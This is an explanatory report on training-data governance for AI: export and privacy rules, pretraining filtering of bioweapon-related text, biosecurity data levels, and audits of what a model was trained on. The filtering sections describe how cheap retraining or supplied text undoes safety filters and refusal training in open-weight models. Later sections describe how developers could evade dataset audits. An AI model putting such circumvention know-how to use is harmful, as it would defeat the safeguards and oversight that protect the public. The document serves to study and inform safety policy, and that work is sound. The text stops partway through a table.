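The Justice Department can block transfers of some datasets that export controls don't cover. Its rule, *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (Federal Register, 2025; 28 CFR Part 202), took effect in April 2025. It names six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The restrictions also apply to "covered persons", who include residents of those countries and, according to Constangy's *What the Sensitive Data Rule means for "bulk data"*, companies based there or at least half owned by one of their governments.

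The rule applies when the data covers more than a set number of Americans.

| Type of data | Applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other "'omic" data, such as measurements of a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face or voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
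| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people |

A dataset that combines several types of data is covered once it reaches the lowest of their thresholds. The rule applies even to anonymised or encrypted data, as Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Issues Final Rule Targeting Bulk Sensitive Personal and US Government-Related Data* points out. It also covers location data about certain government sites in any quantity.

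An American company may not sell or license such data to a covered person. If it sells to a buyer in any other foreign country, the contract must forbid resale to countries of concern. The company may sign vendor, employment and investment agreements that give a covered person access only if it follows federal security requirements, such as encrypting or masking the data. The rule forbids even those agreements for human 'omic data. It exempts a good deal of medical research, including work under federal grants and some clinical trials. It also exempts data that is lawfully public and widely available, so it doesn't apply to ordinary web text.

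Training a model on bulk data inside the United States doesn't by itself break the rule, but selling access to the model might. One of the rule's examples is a chatbot trained on Americans' health data that can reproduce those records when asked. If its maker licenses it to covered persons and knows or should know that it can do this, the licence counts as a prohibited sale of the records. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Issues Final Rule* describes a related case, in which a covered person who knows the algorithm can recover the underlying identifiers from AI-generated information.

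The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 bars data brokers from giving sensitive data on identifiable Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies they control. The ban covers even a single person's record. But it applies only to companies that trade in data they didn't collect from the people concerned, so it doesn't cover a hospital selling its own records. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the act.

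In April 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, barred institutions in the Justice Department's six countries from its controlled-access repositories. These hold genetic and health data that researchers must apply to use. That spring, NIH also told approved users not to share generative AI models trained on its controlled human genomic data, since a model might reveal information about the people whose data it was trained on. Both measures work because NIH decides who gets the data, but it can't recall copies that foreign researchers have already downloaded.

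### China's export reviews

China regulates outgoing data more broadly. Its 2021 Data Security Law gives special protection to "important data", meaning data that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked or misused. A company must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China before sending important data abroad. The category is vague, but since March 2024 companies have had to treat data as important for this purpose only if the authorities have told them it is or announced it publicly.

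The rules for personal data set numerical thresholds, as the American rule does. A company needs the same assessment if, since 1 January of the current year, it has sent abroad ordinary personal data on more than a million people or sensitive data on more than 10,000. For smaller amounts it can usually use a standard contract or a certificate, and it needs neither if the data covers fewer than 100,000 people and none of it is sensitive. Operators of critical infrastructure need an assessment to send any amount of personal data abroad. Free-trade zones can publish their own lists of data that needs review, and Beijing's 2024 list includes AI training data among its fields.

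The assessments block some data transfers and allow others. The administration reported that by March 2025 it had completed 298 assessments, 44 of which involved important data. It rejected seven of the 44, or 16 per cent, and allowed 325 of the 509 items of important data in those applications to leave. The figures exclude any companies that didn't apply because they expected a refusal.

China also has a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. In 2020 the government added systems that recommend content by analysing users' data, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. The catalogue lists techniques, not datasets, so it affects a recommendation algorithm more directly than the viewing records it analyses.

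### Europe's transfer rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data in any quantity, including details on public web pages. A company can send such data without extra safeguards to a country whose protections the European Commission has recognised as adequate. Since 2023 it has also been able to do so to American companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The Commission has not recognised China's protections as adequate, so a company sending data there usually relies on standard contract clauses and must check that Chinese law won't prevent the recipient from honouring them.

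TikTok's case shows how hard that check is to pass. In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined the company €530 million, including €485 million for unlawful transfers. Staff in China could view European users' data remotely, which counts as a transfer even when the servers are elsewhere. TikTok's own assessment had found that Chinese laws on espionage and intelligence differed materially from EU standards, and the commission ruled that the company hadn't shown the data was protected well enough. The commission ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers if it didn't comply within six months, and TikTok appealed.

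In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner applied the same reasoning to an AI company. She asked Apple and Google to consider removing DeepSeek's app from their German stores because it sent users' data to China. Chat records can help a developer improve its models, so such a ban could cut off a continuing supply of training data as well as protect users.

### Three datasets at the border

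Suppose a developer wants to train abroad on scans of 50,000 hospital patients, ordinary web pages, or coding tasks written by experts. Whether the law restricts the transfer depends on where the data starts and where it is going.

| Data | US to China | China to US | EU to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital scans | No sale or licence, even without names | Security assessment, unless truly anonymous | Very difficult, unless truly anonymous |
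| Web text | Allowed | Assessment if it holds enough personal data | Safeguards for the personal data in it |
| Coding tasks | Allowed for most buyers | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

The strongest barriers apply to the hospital archive because it contains health data. The American rule bars its sale to the Chinese developer no matter how carefully the hospital removes names. Chinese and European law do not treat truly anonymous data as personal, but scans are hard to anonymise. In a 2019 experiment at the Mayo Clinic, face-recognition software matched photographs of 70 of 84 volunteers to the correct MRI scans.

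Data transfer rules have little practical effect on web text. A Chinese or European company that sends abroad a corpus containing many names may have to follow them, but a foreign developer can usually crawl the public pages itself. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2003, in a case about a Swedish parishioner's website, that posting personal details online is not in itself a transfer to another country. When a foreign developer crawls those pages, no European company has exported the data, though the developer may still have duties under the GDPR.

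The coding tasks contain almost no personal data, so privacy law hardly applies. They are unpublished, so the American exemption for published information doesn't cover them. Many of them include software, such as a simulated workplace or a grading program, and the export regulations plainly cover software. An American supplier would therefore need a licence to sell them to Zhipu, which the Commerce Department put on its Entity List in January 2025 for supporting China's military modernisation. The supplier could sell the same tasks without a licence to a Chinese lab that isn't on the list, unless it knew of a forbidden use.

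A policy meant to slow a rival's language models would aim for almost the opposite of these results, because tasks written by experts can directly improve a model's coding, while hospital scans do very little for it.

### Is the effect on capability an accident?

Executive Order 14117, the February 2024 order behind the Justice Department's rule, warns that hostile countries could use Americans' data to build and refine AI systems. But its main concern is what those systems could do with the data, such as finding targets for blackmail or espionage. Limiting AI capability was therefore a foreseen effect of the order, but not its chief purpose.

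The thresholds reflect that purpose. They are based on the number of people covered, whereas the value of a training set also depends on its quality and variety. They also apply separately to each pair of seller and buyer. DOJ's *Title 28* adds up transactions involving the same American company over 12 months. Ten unconnected hospitals could each sell scans of 10,000 patients a year to one Chinese developer without exceeding the limit, giving the developer scans of 100,000 patients a year. Hospitals that coordinated their sales to avoid the rule would break its ban on evasion.

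Personal-data laws can limit capability in fields where the scarce training data is personal. A Chinese developer of medical software can use scans from Chinese hospitals but will find fewer examples of conditions that are more common elsewhere. Similarly, a model trained on genetic data from few people of African or European descent may predict their risks badly. The American limit of 100 genomes is low enough to block almost any useful purchase. Proposals to restrict dangerous biological data mostly concern data about pathogens, which these laws don't cover because it isn't about people.

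### Sending the model instead of the data

A foreign developer can avoid moving the data by sending its model to the place where the data is and taking back only the trained parameters. In federated learning, several institutions do this at once. Each trains its own copy of a model on local data and sends the new parameters to a central server, which averages them:

w = Σ (nₖ/n) · wₖ.

Here wₖ is the value of a parameter at institution k, nₖ is the number of examples there and n is the total. If a hospital with 30,000 scans gets 0.2 for some parameter and one with 10,000 scans gets 0.6, the shared model uses 0.3. The institutions then train from the shared model, and the process repeats.

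Dayan, Roth and colleagues (2021) tested this with 20 hospitals around the world, none of which had to give its patients' records to another. They trained a model to predict from chest X-rays, vital signs and laboratory results how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need. Across the hospitals, its average accuracy score was 16 per cent higher than that of models trained at a single site. The method is less practical for large language models, because the sites would have to exchange far more parameters and may not have enough chips.

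It also works legally only if the developer's staff cannot access the data. If Chinese engineers log in to a German hospital's server, that counts as a data transfer under the TikTok decision, and the American rule also covers remote access. The hospital or a trusted local company would therefore have to run the training. The European Health Data Space, an EU law that took effect in 2025, adopts a version of this arrangement. From 2029, approved users will be able to train algorithms on health records inside secure systems and take out only results that contain no personal data.

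A model can itself disclose records that it has memorised. The EU's data protection authorities said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant. A developer can reduce the risk with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no individual's record changes the result much. If D and D′ are datasets that differ by one person, the method guarantees for any set of possible outcomes S that

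P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(result from D′ is in S) + δ,

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. With ε at 0.1, including a person's record can raise the probability of any outcome by only about 11 per cent, apart from that allowance. Lower values give better privacy but need more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate, particularly for rare conditions.

Chinese developers short of chips have taken their data abroad. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. They planned to train a model on rented servers there and bring the result home. The American rule of November 2026 makes this harder by restricting remote access to the chips, but it doesn't restrict taking the data abroad. It applies when a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units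 of BIS's measure of processing performance, roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has clear legal authority for the whole rule, since it had previously advised that renting out computing power wasn't an export.

Training a model where the data is held can fully satisfy a privacy law without limiting capability, because the developer still takes the trained model away. To limit capability, a government would have to control the model as well. The United States has shown it can do this quickly. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the June 2026 order to Anthropic was an unpublished letter, which reportedly relied on controls against military-intelligence uses. Such a letter works on a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but it can't bring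 back weights that have already left the country.

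## Does removing dangerous material from training data keep a capability out of a model?

A developer can leave material out of its training data even when no law restricts that material. Several AI companies do this with text that might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Their aim is to remove only the small share of text that teaches one hazardous skill, not to slow anyone down.

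Filtering matters most for open-weight models, because their makers can't screen users' questions or the models' answers. A maker can train a model to refuse dangerous requests before publishing it, but anyone who has the parameters can train it to stop refusing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note that such safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. They hope that a model that never learned the material will have no hidden knowledge to restore.

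### Finding the text to remove

O'Brien's team built a two-stage filter. A program first searches every document for words from a list of specialist terms. About 92 per cent of documents contain too few of these terms to need further checking, so they stay in the corpus. The rest can go to a classifier, a small language model trained on labelled examples to tell hazardous biology from ordinary text. Because the quick keyword search deals with most documents, the classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training the main model.

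Any such filter will miss some hazardous text and delete some useful text. Suppose 1,000 of a million documents are hazardous, and a filter catches 95 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of the others. It removes 950 hazardous documents, misses 50, and deletes 9,990 harmless ones. A stricter setting would miss fewer but delete more ordinary science. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to delete too much rather than too little. Their strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword search flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of the documents in the pretraining corpus.

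A classifier that does well in tests may still make a poor filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, sorted their test documents best. But when they added it as a second check after a smaller classifier, a model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on questions about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the test documents, which a language model had written, were too unlike real web pages.

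Deleting whole documents is also crude, because a harmless page can contain a few revealing sentences. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up some basic French from English pages that occasionally quoted it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give this example and propose filtering individual tokens instead. In one version the model still reads the flagged tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. Training then lowers

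L = −Σ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where mₜ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. In a stricter version, a placeholder replaces the flagged tokens, so the model never sees them. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. Removing more text compensated for a poor classifier, but it also weakened the model in other subjects.

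### How much the filtered models lost

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some with the filter and some without. They tested the models on biology facts that are related to biological weapons but not dangerous in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice test, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a second version, in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering didn't measurably reduce their general knowledge or common sense.

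Filtering had a weaker effect in Anthropic's experiment, lowering the score on weapons-related questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where guessing would give 25. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33 per cent reduction, because the margin over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. They found no significant drop on ordinary tests, including tests of harmless chemistry and biology. But even the unfiltered model scored so close to guessing that the experiment can't show much about models able to give real help with weapons.

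Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With the stricter token filter, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, it did only as well as one trained with about 1/30 of the compute. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly weakened the models' knowledge of biology but didn't affect subjects further from medicine.

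Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested data filtering on models that learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as a language model learns from text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Performance on other proteins stayed almost the same.

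The tests included predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. The correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest without the filter, but by only 0.071 with it. However, one virus family accounted for most of this difference, and it was the only family in which the team could be confident that the filter had reduced performance.

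### How much retraining the effect withstands

O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of related scientific text. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. The effect of filtering also lasted through harmless retraining on Wikipedia articles, the kind a company might do to adapt a model, whereas the other safeguards quickly stopped working. But the team acknowledges that 10,000 steps is not many, since someone equipped to run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing for one such attempt costs about $50, if a suitable dataset is already available.

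Filtering also compares well with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, the stricter token filter withstood 13 times as much retraining as unlearning did, and document filtering withstood 1.5 times as much.

A newer experiment makes filtering alone look more fragile. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine as a stand-in, and removed documents, starting with the most medical, until they had cut 20 per cent of the tokens. They then added active suppression, in which the model followed every 50 ordinary training steps with one that made it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows how many tokens of retraining each model needed to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one.

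| Safeguard | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

For the larger model, suppression increased the retraining needed to recover the capability about 20-fold and hardly affected the model's predictions of general text. But when document filtering was used alone, retraining on 100,000 tokens was enough to undo it, about 1/200,000 of the text the model had trained on. O'Brien's models withstood thousands of times as much retraining, probably in part because the two teams measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their vocabulary and style, while answering O'Brien's questions required particular facts.

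Retraining the protein models was also cheap. Maiwald and colleagues recovered the lost performance of their largest model with less than $80 of computing. That figure excludes the cost of finding the data, though data on viral proteins is mostly public. The computing cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models.

### Supplying the missing information

Filtering failed when O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt. They prepared 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the summary of a biology paper. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this. But none of the team's defences withstood retraining combined with supplied text. The other four studies concentrate on retraining or leave the question of supplied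 text to later work.

A model with web search can find text that was removed from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search engine, so the model may add little to what they could find alone. This argument is weaker for a more capable model, which could gather scattered papers and explain them to someone who wouldn't have understood them.

Better reasoning may weaken filtering too, because a model can work out some of what it never read. Gupta and colleagues imagine a system that designs a toy rocket from introductory textbooks. Anthropic similarly claims that dangerous skills can spread when one model is trained on another's answers, even if those answers contain little about them. Rathi and Radford also worry that very capable models could learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses. If one token in 10,000 of a 32-trillion-token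 corpus were hazardous, a filter that caught 99 per cent of the hazardous tokens would still miss 32 million.

The published experiments don't settle whether filtering would keep a capability out of much larger models. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models in both Rathi and Radford's experiments and the protein experiments, but the largest model of disclosed size from any of the five teams has 6.9 billion parameters. Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 has over 400 times as many. Rathi and Radford expect filtering to remain useful even if the trend reverses, because a model that has to reason its way to a dangerous answer gives the company's monitoring software more to detect. That would help with a model on the company's own servers, but not with one that anyone can run unmonitored.

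### Facts and skills

Filtering seems to work better at keeping facts out of a model than behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as producing abusive text doesn't depend on any particular knowledge. Other researchers found that models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were sometimes easier to manipulate, perhaps because the models had not learned to recognise what they were supposed to avoid.

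Knowing little about a subject doesn't necessarily prevent a model from learning to refuse questions about it. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model with the stricter token filter refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

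None of the five studies tested whether filtering can keep a model from learning to hack, and it would probably work less well for that. Finding a security flaw takes much the same ability as finding any other bug, and a model learns that ability from code throughout its training data. A developer could remove descriptions of particular attacks, but removing the general skill would make the model bad at programming. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model coding techniques that appear nowhere in its training text.

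### Who chooses what to leave out

Filtering is voluntary, and companies disclose so little about it that outsiders mostly have to take a developer's word for what it removed. OpenAI's documentation for its 2025 open-weight model mentions filtering out harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, 2025) that the big companies could easily do such work but are "incredibly secretive" about their training.

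The tools that filter dangerous material can also remove politically unwelcome material. *Position* (2026), a paper on how safety methods could serve censorship, notes that keyword filters can delete mentions of particular historical events, while filters based on language models can delete whole viewpoints. A government could also manipulate public text to influence foreign models without their developers knowing. Filtering virology doesn't have to lead to censorship, and public rules about what to remove would make abuse easier to notice.

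A developer may also want to keep the knowledge for some users, such as vaccine researchers. Maiwald and colleagues describe an alternative that concentrates the hazardous knowledge in a small part of the model during training. The developer can then give trusted users the complete model and remove that part for everyone else. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) develops this approach.

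### Restricting the most hazardous biological data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling hazardous data before AI developers can get it. The paper sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to how much the data might add to a model's dangerous capabilities.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
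|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of special concern; no restrictions |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread |
| BDL-4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than its known natural forms |

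Bloomfield and colleagues expect the "vast majority" of biological data to fall into BDL-0. In the database used for the protein experiments, proteins from viruses that infect humans made up 0.11 per cent of entries, and all viral proteins together with their close relatives made up 4.8 per cent. The proposal would cover less than these figures suggest, because it concentrates on newly created data.

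Controls would get stricter at each level. Data providers could check users' identities, log their access and hide markers in the files to trace leaks. For especially sensitive data, approved researchers would work inside secure facilities, much like those planned for the European Health Data Space. If they trained a model on highly hazardous data, the model's parameters would have to stay in the facility too.

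Under the proposal, scientists and policymakers would write technical documents that turn the levels into clear rules, and governments would help pay for the secure facilities. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) made the case for data controls to a wider scientific audience in *Science*. More than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). The proposal itself says only that they endorsed data controls in general at a conference. Axios contrasts the idea with the Trump administration's Genesis Mission, which aims to train AI on massive scientific datasets.

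The main scientific uncertainty is whether the levels identify the right data. The higher levels emphasise laboratory measurements of what viruses do, on the assumption that a model can't easily predict this from genetic sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences, and that the levels would need revising if this works broadly. The protein experiments offer some support for the levels, although they tested predictions about proteins rather than the ability to cause harm. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families, performance suffered mainly on those families, so the models hadn't simply inferred the missing patterns from the rest.

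Restrictions could also slow the response to a new disease. A writer at the University of Virginia who admires the proposal raises this worry in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That helps once officials have recognised the outbreak, but researchers may need to share data most urgently in the days before. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would instead have developers check who may use a risky biological model. This leaves the data open but doesn't stop someone from training another model on it.

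### Why new data is easier to restrict

Restriction is most likely to work for datasets that are small, new and expensive to produce. A small dataset contributes little to a model's general abilities, so restricting it takes little from most legitimate users. Nobody has copied a new dataset yet, whereas researchers already have copies of old viral sequences on their computers. If a dataset took skilled scientists months of laboratory work, a developer can't replace it by crawling more web pages or buying more chips.

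In the filtering experiments, retraining a model cost tens of dollars in computing once the right data was available. O'Brien and colleagues relied on a research dataset and tests that cost more than $200,000 to create, and they expect genuinely hazardous material to be harder to assemble. Controlling such data would therefore make filtered open-weight models safer to release.

If one company filters its training data and another doesn't, a person with bad intentions can use the unfiltered model. Access controls on the data restrict both companies, because neither can train on data it can't get. These controls work best when one institution controls a collection, as with the NIH's genetic repositories, and less well when laboratories in several countries can make the same measurements. A well-funded government could still repeat the experiments itself, so access controls would mostly just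 delay it.

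## Can anyone verify what a model was trained on?

Restricting access to data works without any check on the finished model, because a developer can't train on data it never gets. Rules about data that developers already hold, or can easily copy, need a check. If nobody can tell whether a developer broke such a rule, it restrains only developers who choose to follow it. Lack of evidence about what a model was trained on is already a problem for the publisher in *Like Company v Google*. To get such evidence, outsiders can test a finished model for traces of the data, inspect the developer's records, or rely on what the developer discloses.

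### Did the model see this text?

Models usually predict a text better if they have trained on it, and a test called membership inference relies on this. In its simplest form, the tester computes the model's loss on the text (the same quantity L that pretraining lowers) and guesses that the text was in the training set if the loss is low. But a low loss can have other causes. For example, a routine press release that wasn't in the training set may have a lower loss than a strange poem that was, because the press release is easier to predict.

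*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) evaluated existing tests of whether a model was trained on a given text. The researchers used models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on a public corpus called the Pile, so they knew the right answers. In most settings, the tests did barely better than guessing. Training had gone through the huge corpus only a few times, which left little trace of any one text. Text in the corpus also overlaps heavily with text outside it, and even small changes to a text could affect the result.

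Stronger tests correct for how predictable a text is in the first place. The tester trains many reference models, some with the text and some without, and computes

ratio = p(L | model trained with the text) / p(L | model trained without it),

where L is now the suspect model's loss. If that loss is four times as common among reference models that had the text, the ratio is 4. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, scaled this method up to models with a billion parameters, using reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens. It beat guessing, but in practical settings it stayed below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An outsider could hardly repeat this for a leading commercial model, since it would mean training many similar models on similar data.

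### Testing a whole dataset

A signal too weak to identify one paragraph can become convincing over thousands. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, combined paragraph-level results to test documents and collections of documents, and report the first successful membership tests on large language models. Suppose the model's average loss is lower by d on paragraphs it trained on, and losses vary from paragraph to paragraph with a standard deviation of σ. If the tester compares n suspect paragraphs with n similar ones that the model never saw, the difference measured in standard errors is

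z = (d/σ) · √(n/2).

If d is a twentieth of σ, 100 paragraphs give a z of 0.35, which is too low to count as evidence. A novel with 1,000 paragraphs gives a z of 1.1, and chance would produce a score at least that high about one time in eight. An archive of 10,000 paragraphs gives 3.5, which chance would match or exceed about once in 5,000 tests. So a newspaper has a much better chance than a novelist of showing that a developer used its work.

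The comparison text is the weak point. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) explains that it must closely resemble the suspect data but be known to be absent from training, and that few owners have such text. A newspaper could use articles published after the model's release, but the model may predict those less accurately simply because they mention new people and events. With 10,000 paragraphs, even a slight difference of this kind looks like proof of training. The paper proposes having a language model write the comparison text, then correcting for the differences between human and machine writing.

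Newer methods also try to work without token probabilities, which closed services often withhold. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses only the suspect model's written answers. It trains two groups of reference models, one with the data and one without, and checks which group the suspect resembles more. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) instead fine-tunes the suspect model and measures how far its answers shift. The shift is larger for data the model had already trained on, probably because fine-tuning restores what it had partly forgotten. This can work on a closed model if the company lets customers fine-tune it. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) aims to avoid both reference models and comparison text.

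These tests improve on those of 2024, but so far they have succeeded only in researchers' own experiments. A developer that wanted to hide a dataset could rephrase it before training, which would probably weaken any test that depends on the original wording.

### Planted markers and extracted text

The owner of a text can make detection much easier by planting a unique string, often called a canary, in it before release. Hausenloy and colleagues recommend this for people who produce sensitive data. If the string is 12 random lower-case letters, there are 26¹², or about 95 million billion, possibilities. Luck is then not a plausible explanation if a model completes the string correctly when given the words before it. Even a million random guesses would have only about one chance in 95 billion of including the right one.

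Models often can't reproduce a string that appeared only once in their training data, so a more sensitive test ranks strings by the probability the model assigns them. The owner of a page generates 1,000 random strings, publishes one chosen at random on the page and keeps the other 999 secret. Because the choice was random, a model that wasn't trained on the page has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking the published string first. If the owner does this independently on two pages, the chance of a false alarm on both is one in a million. The test doesn't need reference models or comparison text, but it does need access to the model's probabilities.

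Markers miss real copying more often than they falsely indicate it. A developer's quality filters may delete a marker made of random letters as junk. Repeating the string on many pages makes it easier for a model to learn, but also easier for the developer to find and remove. Invented facts are harder to spot, and researchers have used them to trace web scrapers through chatbots' answers. *RepoMark* (2025) develops an audit for models trained on software code. No marker can detect copying that happened before the owner added the marker.

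Without a marker, the strongest evidence is a long passage that the model reproduces word for word. A model that predicted each token of an unfamiliar passage correctly half the time would get 50 in a row about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Heffernan's *AI Is Taking What You Publish and What You Type* cites a January 2026 study in which a commercial chatbot reproduced 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word. That book is exceptionally famous, and a model would reproduce few others so completely.

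Extracting a passage from a model shows that the model was trained on it, but not where the developer got the text. The copy may have come from a pirate library, a licensed edition or fans quoting it online, and the law may treat these sources differently. A failed attempt proves very little, since models don't memorise most of their training data.

### Identifying a student's teacher

A company that suspects a rival of distilling its model can check whether the rival's model (the student) writes like its own (the teacher). *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) tested this on students trained to summarise, answer questions and follow instructions. Counting shared phrases was unreliable. Sequences of parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by two nouns, were more informative, because students reproduced the sequences their teachers used often.

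The method chooses from a fixed list of possible teachers, so it can mislead if the real one isn't on the list. A student might also have learned from several teachers, or picked up a chatbot's patterns from machine-written web pages without its developer querying the chatbot. Later reinforcement learning could make the teacher even harder to identify. The experiments covered students trained for one task, which are easier to trace than a general model also trained on trillions of other tokens. A match might justify an investigation but would be a poor basis for sanctions by itself. Providers' records of suspicious traffic are more direct evidence, though outsiders can't check those either.

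### Checking the developer's records

A cooperative developer can offer much better evidence. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a scheme called proof of learning, in which the developer saves a series of checkpoints during training. Each checkpoint contains the model's parameters at that moment, a list of the data used to reach them, and other settings needed to continue training. The verifier loads one checkpoint, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the two differ by more than a small tolerance, the verifier rejects the proof.

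Repeating every step would take as much computation as the original training, so a verifier would normally check a sample. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats 50 at random. The chance of catching at least one segment with forbidden data is about 93 per cent if the developer used such data in 50 segments, but only 5 per cent if it used it in one. Missing small amounts of forbidden data is a serious gap for dangerous knowledge, because in published experiments a little retraining undid some of the data filters.

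Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use the term "proof of training data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier what data produced a model. They add two checks. In the first, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made in training. This makes it harder to start from a secretly trained model and claim that its parameters were randomly generated. The second check relies on a model's tendency to do unusually well, for a short time, on text it has just been trained on. If a checkpoint doesn't show this effect on the data listed for it, the developer probably skipped that data. In their experiments, the checks caught a wide range of attacks, including every known attack on proof of learning.

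Such proofs show which text went into a model, but someone still has to determine whether that text was stolen, licensed or distilled. The verifier also needs access to parameters and data that companies guard closely, and *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* predicts that commercial concerns will make developers reluctant to provide it. A government could require a proof before a developer sells a model, with inspectors working on the developer's premises, but existing laws require much less.

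### What the law makes developers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose models on the European market to publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must use a compulsory template to name their crawlers, give the period of collection, list the large public datasets they used, and say whether they trained on users' data. They must also list the top 10 per cent of the domains they scraped, or for smaller companies the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A large developer that scraped 40 million domains could therefore leave 36 million off the list, so the owners of most small sites would not learn from it whether their sites were scraped. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the template for accepting broad ranges instead of exact dataset sizes.

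Leading developers were slow to comply. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries as of 12 January 2026, none from a major company. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before the Commission could begin imposing fines. In late August the Commission sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that still hadn't published summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

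By December, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had found 80 summaries for *GPAI Training Transparency* and listed 46 other models that appeared to need one. It had graded 64 of the summaries from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness to people trying to enforce their rights.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
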